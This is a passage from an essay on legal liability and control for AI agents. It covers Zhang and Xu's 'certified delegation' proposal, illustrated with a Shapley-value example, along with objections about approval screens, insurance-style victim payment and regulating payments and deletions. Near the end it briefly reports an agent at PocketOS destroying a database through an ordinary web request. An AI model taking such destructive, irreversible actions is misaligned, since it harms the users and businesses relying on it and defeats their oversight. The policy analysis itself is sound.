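Users also lose control when a bank or website blocks their agent. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask whether the platform, the user or a certification scheme should decide if a person may use an agent inside their own account. Their proposed "delegation right" would let an account holder authorise software to do things the holder can already do, within set limits, and withdraw permission at any time.

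The argument is about investment. The user, the agent company and the platform each spend money on making automation work, and only then bargain over the proceeds. Zhang and Xu assume that each gets its Shapley value, the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. In a much simplified version, suppose an automated bookkeeping service is worth $90 and costs the agent company $40 to build. If the platform can veto it, nothing works until all three agree, and each gets

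$90 ÷ 3 = $30

The company would lose $10, so it never builds the service. If the user has a right to let the agent onto the platform, the platform's consent adds nothing, and the user and the company get $45 each. The company then makes a $5 profit, so it builds the service.

An unlimited right would create a different problem, because some of the harm from a careless agent falls on the platform and other people. Zhang and Xu therefore favour "certified delegation" where both problems matter. A platform could refuse an uncertified agent, but it could not refuse a certified one merely because it is software. Certification would require, among other things, explicit authorisation, an audit trail and a way for the user to end the agent's access. In their simulations, certification reduces losses compared with either extreme, but the numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real platform.

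The proposal gives suppliers a commercial reason to build controls, which liability law alone does not. A certified agent with its own login and a $200 limit could access a bank account that Citi's current rules would bar it from. But certification does not by itself settle who pays if a criminal hijacks the agent, and the certification could be out of date as soon as the supplier changed the model.

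### Objections and replies

Excusing the user of an AI agent can be consistent with making employers and manufacturers pay for harm they did not directly control. An employer can train, instruct and dismiss an employee, and generally does not answer for an independent contractor, whose methods it does not direct. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that in the law of agency, too, the person who delegates keeps a right of control, and that fear of liability keeps human agents in check. Software has no such fear, and a customer cannot retrain a rented model. The paper argues that if a company's software represented a customer, the company would have to be the legal agent and take full responsibility for the software.

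The objection is stronger when an outsider suffers the harm. The timber merchant whose bank details went to a stranger should not have to wait for compensation while two companies argue about who could have stopped the agent. British motor insurers avoid this delay by paying the victim first and settling who bears the loss later. Control is a better basis for dividing a loss between user and supplier than for deciding whether an outsider gets paid.

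People also fail to use the controls they have, as Anthropic's experiment with permission requests showed. This is a good argument against relying on approval buttons, but a spending limit or a 48-hour delay on deletions works even if the user is asleep. The law should favour controls like these, and an agent should not go ahead if nobody answers its request for approval. A delay is still a nuisance to a customer who urgently needs to delete leaked data, so people who know what they are doing must be able to override it.

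A law that ties liability to control could also give suppliers a new excuse. They could add an approval screen and point to the user's click, creating another moral crumple zone. The British handover rule carries this risk, since a distracted person who takes over too early may get the blame. The best protection is to define control by what an ordinary user can actually do, which requires the relevant information, enough time and the power to refuse. The supplier holds most of the evidence, so it should have to prove that the user had all three. A record that someone clicked "approve" would not be enough on its own. Under section 4A-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank must similarly prove that it followed the agreed security procedure.

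A rule based on control would not need to make open-source authors supervise the people who download their code. They cannot do this, and a duty to try might stop them publishing. An author who publishes a framework and has no further role does not provide continuous support, so the European Parliament's definition of a backend operator would probably not have covered them. A company that hosts the same framework for paying customers could add limits and logs, and should be liable for leaving them out. People who run free code themselves would have nobody to claim from, unless the fault lay in a model they rented, in which case the model's supplier should be liable for its own part.

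Finally, driving is a much better-defined task than most of what agents do. Roads have signs and speed limits, and courts have decades of experience judging whether someone drove carefully. An agent might reorganise a filing system and then negotiate with a supplier, and there is no equivalent of the highway code for either. Legislators could partly solve this by regulating actions instead of whole tasks, much as the British Act authorises particular features in particular conditions. Sending money, deleting data and contacting strangers are recognisable whatever the agent is working on. Payments would be a sensible place to start, because the amount and the recipient are clear and banks already have rules about both.

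A rule tying liability to control would be harder to write for coding agents. At PocketOS, the agent destroyed the database with an ordinary web request, which the agent's own software might not have recognised as a deletion. Railway, which carried out the request, did recognise it as one, so the rule would have to cover the services that carry out an agent's commands as well as the companies that sell the agent.
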